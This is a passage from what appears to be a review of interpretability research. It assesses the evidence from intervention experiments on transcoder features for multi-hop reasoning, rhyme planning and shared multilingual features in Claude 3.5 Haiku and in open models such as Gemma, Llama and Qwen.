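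They then collected ten sets of three to five similar-looking features. In each set, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to change it. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 from example texts alone. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. The test is small, but it suggests that the usual descriptions barely help identify which of several similar features matters on a prompt.

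The argument for testing features in groups is that many features contribute to the same effect, so suppressing one may change little even if the group is essential. A group test can support a claim about the group, but any claim about a single feature requires intervening on that feature alone.

### Directions the model doesn't normally use

A successful intervention can even create a connection that the model doesn't use. Let the residual stream contain two numbers, $u$ and $v$. On one prompt $u$ is 1 and on another it is −1, but no later part of the model reads it. The output depends on $v$, which is 0 on both prompts. Now take a direction that combines $u$ and $v$ equally, and copy the activity along this direction from the second prompt to the first:

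$$(1, 0) \;\to\; (0, -1)$$

The output changes because $v$ is now −1, although neither number caused any difference between the prompts in the unmodified model. Ablating the direction would also change $v$, to −0.5, so avoiding amplification doesn't solve the problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* reports that Makelov and colleagues found this kind of illusion in experiments that copied activity from one prompt to another.

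A transcoder feature is less likely than an arbitrary direction to have this fault, because training fits its output vector to what the MLPs write. But the fit is imperfect, and a feature can combine directions that the model uses separately. Detailed predictions also help, because an accidental route to the output is unlikely to change the predicted intermediate features, leave parallel paths unchanged and produce a specific new answer.

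### Random features and predictions made in advance

Intervening on random features as well as the chosen ones shows how much effect any similar intervention would have. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) made this comparison for a tool that explains circuits to non-specialists. Ablating features and paths from cross-layer transcoder graphs changed the output probability substantially more than ablating random ones.

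Birardi and Paulo ran a stricter comparison, using random sets with the same number of features in each layer as the labelled groups. As a second baseline, they used the graph's most influential features, regardless of label, up to the same total influence. Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states, intervening on the labelled groups changed the answer to the intended capital in 72.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent for the random sets and 4.2 percent for the most influential features.

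Birardi and Paulo got the 72.8 percent figure by searching: they counted a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and they adjusted the strength when the default failed. With only the state and capital groups at the default strength, the rate was 43.6 percent. The random sets also got an adjustable strength and three attempts per pair, so the search can't explain most of the gap.

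Suppression was a much weaker test than redirection. In three of the four subjects, random sets of features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. A drop in the original answer alone may therefore be little evidence about whether the features have the right labels.

People who judge the results can also introduce bias. For ten of its experiments, *DifFRACT* had annotators compare pairs of images without knowing which one the researchers had altered. In an experiment on the model's tendency to give objects their usual colours, intervening on features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than intervening on the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than intervening on features chosen because they were active at the same time.

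Another safeguard is to set a pass mark before analysing the data. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies very small language models, argues that this keeps researchers from quietly weakening a claim after it fails. Using its own pass marks, the paper found that in one case a common gradient-based estimate of intervention effects ran opposite to the measured effects late in training.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, combined a preregistered test with a question that single interventions can't answer: does a component's effect stay the same when another component changes? Suppose B normally copies A, and both equal 1. One mechanism gives the output $a + b$, and another gives

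$$a + b + (a - 1)(b - a)$$

Changing A to 3 makes B equal 3 as well, and both formulas give 6. Changing only B to 3 gives 4 under both. The formulas give different results only if a researcher sets A to 3 and holds B at 1, in which case the first gives 4 and the second gives 0.

Kadu and colleagues ran the missing combinations on two connected attention heads in GPT-2 small, part of a well-studied circuit for working out which person a sentence refers to. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62 percent of its typical size. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its size criteria in all eight sentence templates. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The experiment tested attention heads rather than transcoder features, but the same question arises for features whenever researchers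 test supernodes one at a time and then draw them as a single circuit.

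## Evidence for multi-step reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues claim that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it internally represents Texas, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions, and uses that representation to reach "Austin". They also describe a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that works alongside this two-step route.

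The main rival explanation is that Haiku saw similar sentences in training and simply memorized the completion. The answer alone can't settle this, because both routes lead to "Austin". The argument for the two-step route therefore rests on evidence from inside the model:

| Evidence | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The graph has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" | The substitute only looks up the answer | Whether Haiku works the same way |
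| Inhibiting "Dallas" lowers "Texas" but hardly affects "say a capital", and inhibiting "capital" does the reverse | All these features form a single chain, or any disturbance lowers them all | Whether "Texas" affects the answer |
| Replacing the Texas features with California's changes the answer to "Sacramento" | "Texas" is a by-product of reading "Dallas" that can't affect the answer | How much the answer normally depends on "Texas" |

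Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. The fall in "Texas" activity is still weak evidence, because "Dallas" feeds it directly and the experimental setup nearly guarantees such effects. The changes in Haiku's answers are more informative. With "Dallas" inhibited, Haiku named other state capitals, and with "say a capital" inhibited, it gave answers that were not capitals. But inhibiting "Dallas" weakens the shortcut as well as the two-step route, so this experiment can't separate them.

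Replacing the Texas features with California ones can distinguish multi-step reasoning from a memorized link between Dallas and Austin. To find the California features, the researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which gave a graph of the same shape. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The memorized link doesn't explain this answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and the link would still have favoured "Austin".

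### What a strong swap can't measure

A successful swap shows that the route through the state can control the answer. It doesn't show that this route normally does most of the work. Suppose "Austin" gets 2 points from the Texas features and 6 from the shortcut, and the California features would give "Sacramento" 2 points at their usual strength. The result then depends on how hard the researcher pushes:

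| Intervention | Austin | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 |
| Texas removed, California at its usual strength | 6 | 2 |
| Texas at −4 times, California at 10 times its usual strength | −2 | 20 |

The strong swap succeeds even though the shortcut supplied three quarters of Austin's score. A reproduction of the experiment in Gemma 2 2B used these multipliers, so they are realistic.

Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in places that are not US states, and some of these swaps needed larger injections. They suggest that the features in those swaps fit less naturally into the mechanism active on the original prompt. That would make sense if the step from place to capital were tuned to states, which the prompt asks about, rather than working equally well for any place. But features also differ in how active they usually are and in how strongly they affect later layers, and these differences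 could explain the larger injections instead.

### Why finding a step means more than missing one

The known gaps in the graph could hide parts of the shortcut or the two-step route, but they don't explain why a Texas feature would appear. Error nodes might contain more of either route. Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why the heads at the end of the prompt read from "Dallas".

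Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) tend to skip steps, which strengthens the claim that the model reasons in multiple steps. A CLT could have handled this prompt with a single lookup feature for Dallas and capitals, yet the Texas features appeared.

The same tendency makes a step's absence from the graph weak evidence that the model skipped it. Suppose a CLT graph shows the middle step 60 percent of the time when the model takes it, and 5 percent of the time when the model doesn't. A researcher who starts out 50 percent confident that the model takes the step should become about 92 percent confident after seeing it in the graph, but should only drop to about 30 percent after not seeing it. A graph that goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" would therefore not show that the model had memorized the answer.

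A visible middle step could still reflect a chain of word associations rather than multi-step reasoning. A feature labelled "Texas" might respond to anything Texan and promote words common in texts about Texas, including "Austin", without using any fact about capitals. However, inhibiting the "say a capital" features stopped Haiku from naming any capital, which counts against this explanation.

The California features used in the swap might write partly along the direction for "Sacramento". Activating them would then insert the answer along with the state, and the change to "Sacramento" would be weak evidence of a second step. Ruling this out requires an experiment that separates the state from the answer by depth in the model, and a later study of newer Claude models included one.

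### The same step in Gemma and Llama

The *circuit-tracer* paper repeats the Dallas experiment in Gemma 2 2B, using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The graph again contained a group of Texas features at the token "Dallas", from layer 4 to layer 20. On a reworded version of the prompt, Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 44.1 percent. Swapping the Texas features for California features put "Sacramento" first at 30.3 percent and reduced "Austin" to 8.7 percent. The finding is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Haiku or its dictionary. But both experiments used the same kind of transcoder, so they could share its faults.

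Arora and colleagues traced Llama 3.1 8B through its own neurons instead of using transcoders. The neurons they picked out by hand fell into the same six groups as in the Haiku study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capital of another state. The test was lenient because they chose the strength for each group from a range of −4 to 4 times its normal activity.

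A milder experiment gives better evidence. The researchers set the most influential "say a capital" neuron to between zero and twice its normal activity on 50 questions about state capitals. In most cases, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, as from "Austin" to "Texas". When the last step fails, the model outputs the result of the previous step instead. There would be no reason to expect this failure from a model that had only memorized "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair.

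### Patching the middle concept directly

Other studies change or read the middle concept without a replacement model. The newest of these, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), followed a model as it learned to combine linked facts. In a question that passes through a bridge entity, as the Dallas example passes through Texas, it replaced the model's layer-5 vector for that entity with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. In the Dallas example, this would mean using the "Texas" vector that the model produces when it processes a fact about Houston. If the model still answers correctly, the second step can use the concept regardless of which fact produced it.

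The paper measured how often this worked throughout training and concluded that models learn to combine facts as their representations of an entity in different contexts become aligned. A model can know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and still fail to combine them if the representation of Texas it gets from the first fact doesn't let it recall the second. Something similar might explain why Haiku needed a stronger intervention for places that are not states.

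*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models from July 2026, comes closest to repeating the Haiku swap without a transcoder. For each word in the vocabulary, its method finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. It does this by averaging, over a thousand texts, how small changes at one layer affect the final layer. With $v_s$ and $v_t$ for the directions of the original and the new concept, the swap is

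$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad V = [v_s\ \ v_t], \quad c = V^{+}h$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If the stream contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap leaves it with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and changes nothing else. In this basic form the swap only exchanges amounts already there, so it avoids the large multipliers of the transcoder experiments.

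For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6. The researchers then tried 50 two-step questions, choosing each new concept at random from the same category as the original. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

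This study also tested whether the swap inserts the answer along with the middle concept. If the "ant" direction worked only because it contained some "6", swapping the concepts should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers directly. In Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect earlier by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. The model therefore uses the middle concept before it works out the answer, at least where the swap succeeds.

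Another experiment bears on whether the middle concept is a real concept or a bundle of word associations. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the right one for China. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, similar swaps produced the right new answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, so the result is stronger evidence for the Texas step than for a middle step in arithmetic.

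The researchers also removed the ten most active of these directions at every position. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests barely changed. However, scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, also fell sharply. This makes the result less decisive evidence of multi-step reasoning, because the damage was not limited to questions with a middle step.

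Here too, failing to find a step is weaker evidence than finding one. An older tool, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from its intermediate layers. The Claude study found that when the model computes an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip to the answer. A tool trained to match outputs can therefore miss a step that another tool finds in the same model.

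### Longer chains are less orderly

The Dallas graph suggests that the model works out each fact only after the one before it. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions that combine two to four facts. They copied the model's internal state at one layer into a different prompt and checked which entities the model then mentioned. Llama 3 8B followed the expected order on two-fact questions. On average, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 5, at the last token of the question's subject, and the answer around layer 10, at the end of the question.

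With four facts, the order reversed, and the final answer was readable around layer 4, before the first bridge entity appeared around layer 6. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them. This doesn't prove that the model skips the chain, because it may not use the answer that is readable in those early layers. But the Dallas result can't simply be extended to longer questions.

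### How often models take both steps

The Haiku study can't show how often multi-step reasoning occurs. Its researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and describe the published cases as successes that show a mechanism exists. In the joint report on circuit tracing, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen likewise call attribution graphs "execution traces" of single prompts, which can't directly show how a model stores facts in general.

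Models often fail to combine facts they know. The following figures, calculated from the counts that Liu and colleagues give, cover only questions for which the model knew every separate fact:

| Model | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 44% correct | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% correct | 41% | 41% |

A model may answer a question correctly through a shortcut if it has seen the question's first and last entities together in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions where this might have happened in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* The Dallas question would be a poor fit for such a test, because many texts mention both Dallas and Austin.

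Made-up facts offer even tighter control, because no training text could have contained the combined answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on such facts. The models failed to combine two made-up facts but could combine a made-up fact with a real one, which is firm evidence that models can take two steps internally.

The ability also seems to develop late. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most of the newly trained models scored near chance on a simple two-step question about birth years. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, began to do better, and they lost most of that advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Commercial models do better. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026) reports that,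 without writing out any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 percent.

These scores don't show which route produced a correct answer. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for the middle result inside Llama 3 3B by applying the model's final matrix to its intermediate layers. The English opposite appeared in nearly every example when the task was to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish. But when the task was to find the birth year of a film's director, the director appeared in almost no examples, even when the model answered correctly.

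In 82 percent of examples, the middle result was either clearly present, ranking first or second among all tokens at some layer, or clearly absent, never reaching the top ten. The two-step pattern was rarer in tasks where one fixed shift could bring the input's embedding close to the answer's vector in the final matrix. Whether the middle result appeared was only weakly related to accuracy, so direct answers are not simply errors. Some apparent shortcuts may still involve a middle step that the method couldn't read.

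The wording of a question may also affect whether the model reasons in two steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick mostly gave the model example pairs without naming the two steps, to avoid encouraging it to take them. The Dallas prompt, by contrast, mentions "the state", which may make the two-step route more likely.

The best available estimate of how often a Claude model reasons through a middle step is therefore 54 to 70 percent, the share of simple questions on which swapping the middle concept redirected the answer. The model may have used shortcuts on some of the remaining questions, and on others the swap may have missed a concept that the model did use. Even a successful swap doesn't rule out that a shortcut also contributed, as in the Dallas case. To measure how much the shortcut contributed there, researchers would have to remove the Texas features without amplifying anything else and see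 how much of Austin's lead remains.

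## Evidence for planning

In the Dallas example, the middle concept helps choose the next word. Lindsey and colleagues also claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses some words well before writing them. When it completes a rhyming couplet, it often activates features for possible last words before starting the second line, then writes a line that leads to one of them. A model that improvised would instead write the line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end.

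### What counts as planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that does both of these things:

- It causes the model to output that word or concept later, beyond the next token (forward planning).
- It causes the model to write a context that suits the word or concept (backward planning).

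To show that a model plans, it is not enough to read a future word from its activity, or even to show that this activity causes the word. A probe could easily predict the output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but such a model has no need to plan. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the only word in between, "is", would fit any capital, so the model has done nothing to prepare for "Austin".

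Hanna and Ameisen also tested a case that earlier researchers had counted as planning. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. A probe could use activity at the end of the prompt to predict which of four common animals Llama 3 8B would choose, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activity at that position with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the story switched to the other animal less than 10 percent of the time. The sentences also did little to prepare for the animal, since "small" and "curious" can describe many animals.

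The forward condition is easy to meet in couplets because the last word of the first line determines the rhyme. Changing the model's representation of that word should change the rhyme even if the model improvises. The evidence for planning would be stronger if the rhyme depended on activity at the line break that follows that word, or if the intervention also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

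### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, features on the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break. These in turn promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected to find improvisation, with features for the sound and for the subject together promoting "rabbit" at the end.

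To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature taken from another poem, at each token position in turn. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. If the "green" feature only promoted the next word, it should have had its main effect just before the end of the line.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line, ending in "habit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Suppression is especially informative here because it changes features that Haiku had activated by itself.

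In a broader test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. The injected word did not have to rhyme. For example, injecting the "green" feature after "The silver moon casts its gentle light" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

This figure is stronger evidence of forward planning than of backward planning, because a line could count as a success even if its earlier words didn't lead up to the last one. For example, one published success describes a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". Another line, listed as a success for "rabbit", ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal and not just the word.

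The figure also doesn't measure how often Haiku plans on its own, because the researchers supplied the planned word. When they looked for planned words that Haiku had chosen itself, they found features for them in about half the poems they investigated. In the other poems, they could not tell whether the transcoder lacked a feature for the planned word or Haiku had not planned.

### Planning one word ahead

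Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders to look for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task required the model to plan only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", the model has to anticipate "accountant" or another word that begins with a vowel sound.

Researchers tested models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. All the models chose "a" correctly more than 80 percent of the time, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did so for "an". The two smallest always wrote "a". Inability to produce the later word doesn't explain such failures, because in a similar task that required "is" or "are", small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

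The graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the article. Hanna and Ameisen set these features to zero on questions the models had answered correctly, which lowered the probability of the correct article. Multiplying the features by five on questions the models had got wrong raised that probability sharply. Both effects occurred almost entirely in cases that called for "an". This makes sense because "a" is much more common, so a model can use it by default and needs the planned word only to produce "an".

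The "accountant" feature might promote "an" only because its vector happens to point partly along the direction for "an". To check this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, and strengthening the planning features now hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the influence had therefore passed through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an".

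Another objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single expression spread over several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also use planning features to write "there is 1 dog", which is less plausible as a fixed expression. This is good evidence of planning over a very short distance, especially because ablating features at their normal activity had an effect. In Spanish, however, where models had to choose between "el" and "la", the researchers found few planning features, and changing them had little effect.

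### Couplets in Qwen-3

A couplet requires planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 first lines. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time, or about 80 percent if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

In the larger models, the graphs suggested a procedure with little planning. The model writes most of the second line before using the rhyme. Near the end, some features detect that the line is about to finish and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyming sound are active. Attention copies this information forward, and the model picks a word that fits.

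Because the graph freezes attention, the researchers had to test this account separately. Early in the line, they strengthened the features for an approaching line ending, and all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words sooner than usual. When they suppressed those features, the larger models rhymed less than 20 percent of the time on couplets they had originally rhymed.

The researchers then tested both conditions for planning. At the end of the first line, they reversed the original rhyme features at three times their strength and added features for another rhyme at seven times their normal activity. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, not far below its usual success rate. Rhyme information at the end of the first line therefore affects the later word, which meets the forward condition.

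To test the backward condition, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, then had the model complete each one while still steering it toward the new rhyme. If the words of the steered line led up to the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to produce that rhyme after it. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line, so the changes steering made to the middle of the line did not clearly help.

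The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models showed hints of planning over short phrases. In a few couplets, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in ordinary stories, the largest model sometimes adapted the words before the target word. But only about 10 percent of its outputs were coherent, contained the target word and prepared for it.

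### The effective position in Gemma and Llama

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku experiment in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using public cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). One Gemma prompt set up a rhyme with "about" and stopped just before the last word of the next line. Jacopin suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and activated one for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 45.7 percent at one position and stayed near 0.000005 percent at all the others. Llama showed the same pattern with the word "that", whose probability reached 77.7 percent.

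The paper originally called this position the planning site. A correction in July 2026 identified it as the final token of the prompt, just before the predicted word, and stated that the line break has no causal effect in these models. Activating an "around" feature at the final token can promote "around" as the next word without any plan. The experiment therefore reproduced the effect at a single position, but not at the one that had suggested planning. Large effects were also uncommon. Only nine of the 136 combinations of prompt and injected word tested with the smaller Gemma dictionary gave the injected word a probability of at least 10 percent.

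The follow-up *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026) found that random features also usually had their largest effect at the final token, though the effect was much smaller. The position of the peak is therefore weak evidence about planning. Jacopin also ran a better test, ending the prompt at the line break so that the model had to write the whole line. When steered at the line break, Gemma began 703 of 720 lines with "around" but generally kept the original rhyme or failed to rhyme. One line was "Around the town, she went about." The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but the increase disappeared when Jacopin excluded lines that contained the injected word.

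These features came from a search for units that promote particular words, so they might not be the ones that represent a plan. Jacopin therefore also ran a test without a transcoder. Two poems were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Jacopin copied Gemma's entire state at the line break, in every layer, from one poem to the other. Gemma then used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying. The test could have detected a rate as low as 1.4 percent. The states at the line break differed between the poems, so they contained information about the rhyme, but Gemma didn't measurably use it to choose the rhyme.

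*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with the original carrot prompt. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," but none of the circuits examined met both of the paper's criteria for planning, so a good rhyme does not prove that a model planned it.

### Steering without a transcoder

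Jacopin's first paper also reported that six other methods failed to redirect Gemma's rhymes, and it originally concluded that CLTs were necessary to observe planning. The correction limits that claim to the six methods tested. According to the paper's appendix, four of the six injected transcoder features but chose them differently.

Maar and colleagues had more success with a simple steering vector. They collected 85 training lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as lines ending in "-ight" or "-ing". For one layer and one position at the end of the line, they calculated

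$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\bar{x}_{\text{new}}$ is the average residual stream for lines in the new rhyme family, and $\bar{x}_{\text{old}}$ is the average for lines in the original family. Adding $s$ at that position should shift the rhyme from the old family to the new one. This worked in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and most produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

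Jacopin counted a success only when a particular word became the model's top prediction, whereas Maar and colleagues accepted any word in the new rhyme family at the end of a freely written line. Jacopin's methods also added new features without suppressing the original rhyme, which the paper gives as another reason they failed. In the follow-up, Jacopin tried the steering vectors of Maar and colleagues on three models and found that they did affect rhyming, halving the rate of rhymes on Llama 3.2 3B and raising it on Gemma 2 2B. Planning research therefore doesn't require a CLT, although a vector for a whole rhyme family can't show whether a model has chosen a particular word.

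Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in the models' lines set up the rhymes. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure this, the researchers removed the first line and the final word, then had the model complete the rest. If the model often completes "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light" even without a first line to rhyme with, the earlier words have set up the rhyme.

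In all 23 models, the regenerated word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance. Shared subject matter could explain some of this, since a first line about the night makes a second line about the stars likely, and that line may well end in "bright". But when steering changed the rhyme family and the first line stayed the same, the regenerated words matched the new family at close to the usual rate. Subject matter is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, unless the steering vectors also carried subjects common to their training lines.

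This seems to conflict with the weak backward planning in Qwen-3, but the tests differ in how much preparation they require. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word, so the line had to help beyond what the steering already did. In the test by Maar and colleagues, the model no longer had the first line to guide it, so one suitable word near the end, such as "golden", could be enough to change the result. Further analysis of Gemma 2 9B supports late preparation. In four examples, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 percent of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations, and they usually contributed significantly only toward the end of the line.

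### The line break in larger models

Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, extended the comparison to models with up to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model on two first lines with different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". They then copied the state at one token from one run into the other, in all layers, and counted how often the completion took the other line's rhyme. Each figure is based on 100 completions from five pairs of lines:

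| Model | New rhyme after copying the last word's state | New rhyme after copying the line break's state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes predicted the upcoming rhyme word much better from the line break than from the first token of the new line in Gemma 3 27B and in the largest Qwen and Llama models. This was misleading, because copying the line break's state almost never changed the rhyme in those Qwen and Llama models. Information about the rhyme was present at the line break, but the models used the last word of the first line to produce it.

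In Gemma 3 27B, control of the rhyme moved from the last word of the line to the line break. Copying the last word's state from another line at a single layer often changed the rhyme in the early layers, but much less often from around layer 30. At about the same depth, copying the line break's state began to work, changing the rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they let the other line's last word act only through these heads, the rhyme changed 57 percent of the time. These rates are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of lines, but steering vectors gave the same overall result.

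Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break. Jacopin suggested that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B might be too small to use it, but Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use it either, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B does. Both models that use it are from Google's Gemma family, but other Gemma models don't, and nobody has yet identified the relevant difference in architecture or training.

### What other researchers have reproduced

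The claim that Haiku plans its rhymes has several parts, and the evidence from open models differs for each:

| Part of the claim | Evidence from open models |
|---|---|
| Activity at the end of the first line controls the later rhyme | Reproduced in all 23 models tested with steering vectors |
| The line break itself controls the rhyme | Reproduced in Gemma 3 27B by two groups and in Gemma 2 9B by one, but not in Gemma 2 2B or in the Qwen-3 and Llama 3 models tested |
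| The planned rhyme shapes the words before it | Some evidence in all 23 models, but little in Qwen-3 under a stricter test |
| Features for particular candidate words are active at the line break | Not reproduced |
| A word injected at the line break usually ends the line | Not reproduced |

The best-supported finding is that the end of the first line controls the rhyme, but this is also the easiest to explain without planning, because most of the models may simply be using that line's last word. Gemma 3 27B comes closest to Haiku. The line break controls its rhyme, and Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break affected the words leading up to the rhyme about as much as steering at the first line's last word. But these experiments changed the rhyme family and did not show that Gemma had selected a particular word.

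The most striking part of the claim, that a model considers "rabbit" and "habit" before it starts the line, therefore rests on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can't inspect that model or its transcoder, and Jacopin notes that the original report omits the steering strengths and baseline probabilities. The evidence within Haiku is fairly strong, though, because suppressing one candidate led to a line written to end with the other. Other researchers could use the public transcoders for Gemma 3 27B to look for candidate words at the line break and suppress them there.

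## Evidence for shared multilingual features

The last of the three best-known findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku is that it answers the same question in English, French and Chinese through largely the same internal steps. People often run together three claims here, and each needs different evidence:

- Shared features: the same features are active when the model reads the same content in different languages.
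- A shared circuit: those features also do the same work in producing the answer.
- An internal language: the model "thinks" in English, or in no language at all.

A feature can be active in three languages but affect the answer in only one, so shared features don't guarantee a shared circuit. A model could also use one circuit for every language and still represent its concepts in a form closest to English.

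### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a sentence giving the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Given the French version, *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, Haiku continued with "grand". The three attribution graphs had a similar structure. Features for smallness and for antonyms led to "say large" features that are active in many languages. Separately, features that detect the language, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French text, helped select the language of the answer.

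The groups that the researchers labelled multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of those 20 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A graph includes only active features, and pruning keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the output. The other 10 had too little influence on at least one prompt to survive pruning. The remaining seven features were inactive on at least one prompt.

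The count of 20 supports the claim of shared features, but the count of 10 is weaker support for a shared circuit because the influential features differ quite a bit from prompt to prompt. The count of 10 may understate the similarity, since a feature just below the cutoff on one prompt could have nearly as much influence there as on the others. Neither count measures how much of Haiku's computation is shared across languages, because the researchers had already picked these features for looking multilingual.

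### Three swaps

Better evidence for a shared circuit comes from interventions in Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues changed one part of the task at a time:

| Part of the task | Change | Where | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym features replaced with synonym features | Middle layers, last token | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Smallness features replaced with heat features | Early layers, on the word for "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
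| Language | Language-detection features replaced with another language's | First few layers, last token | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

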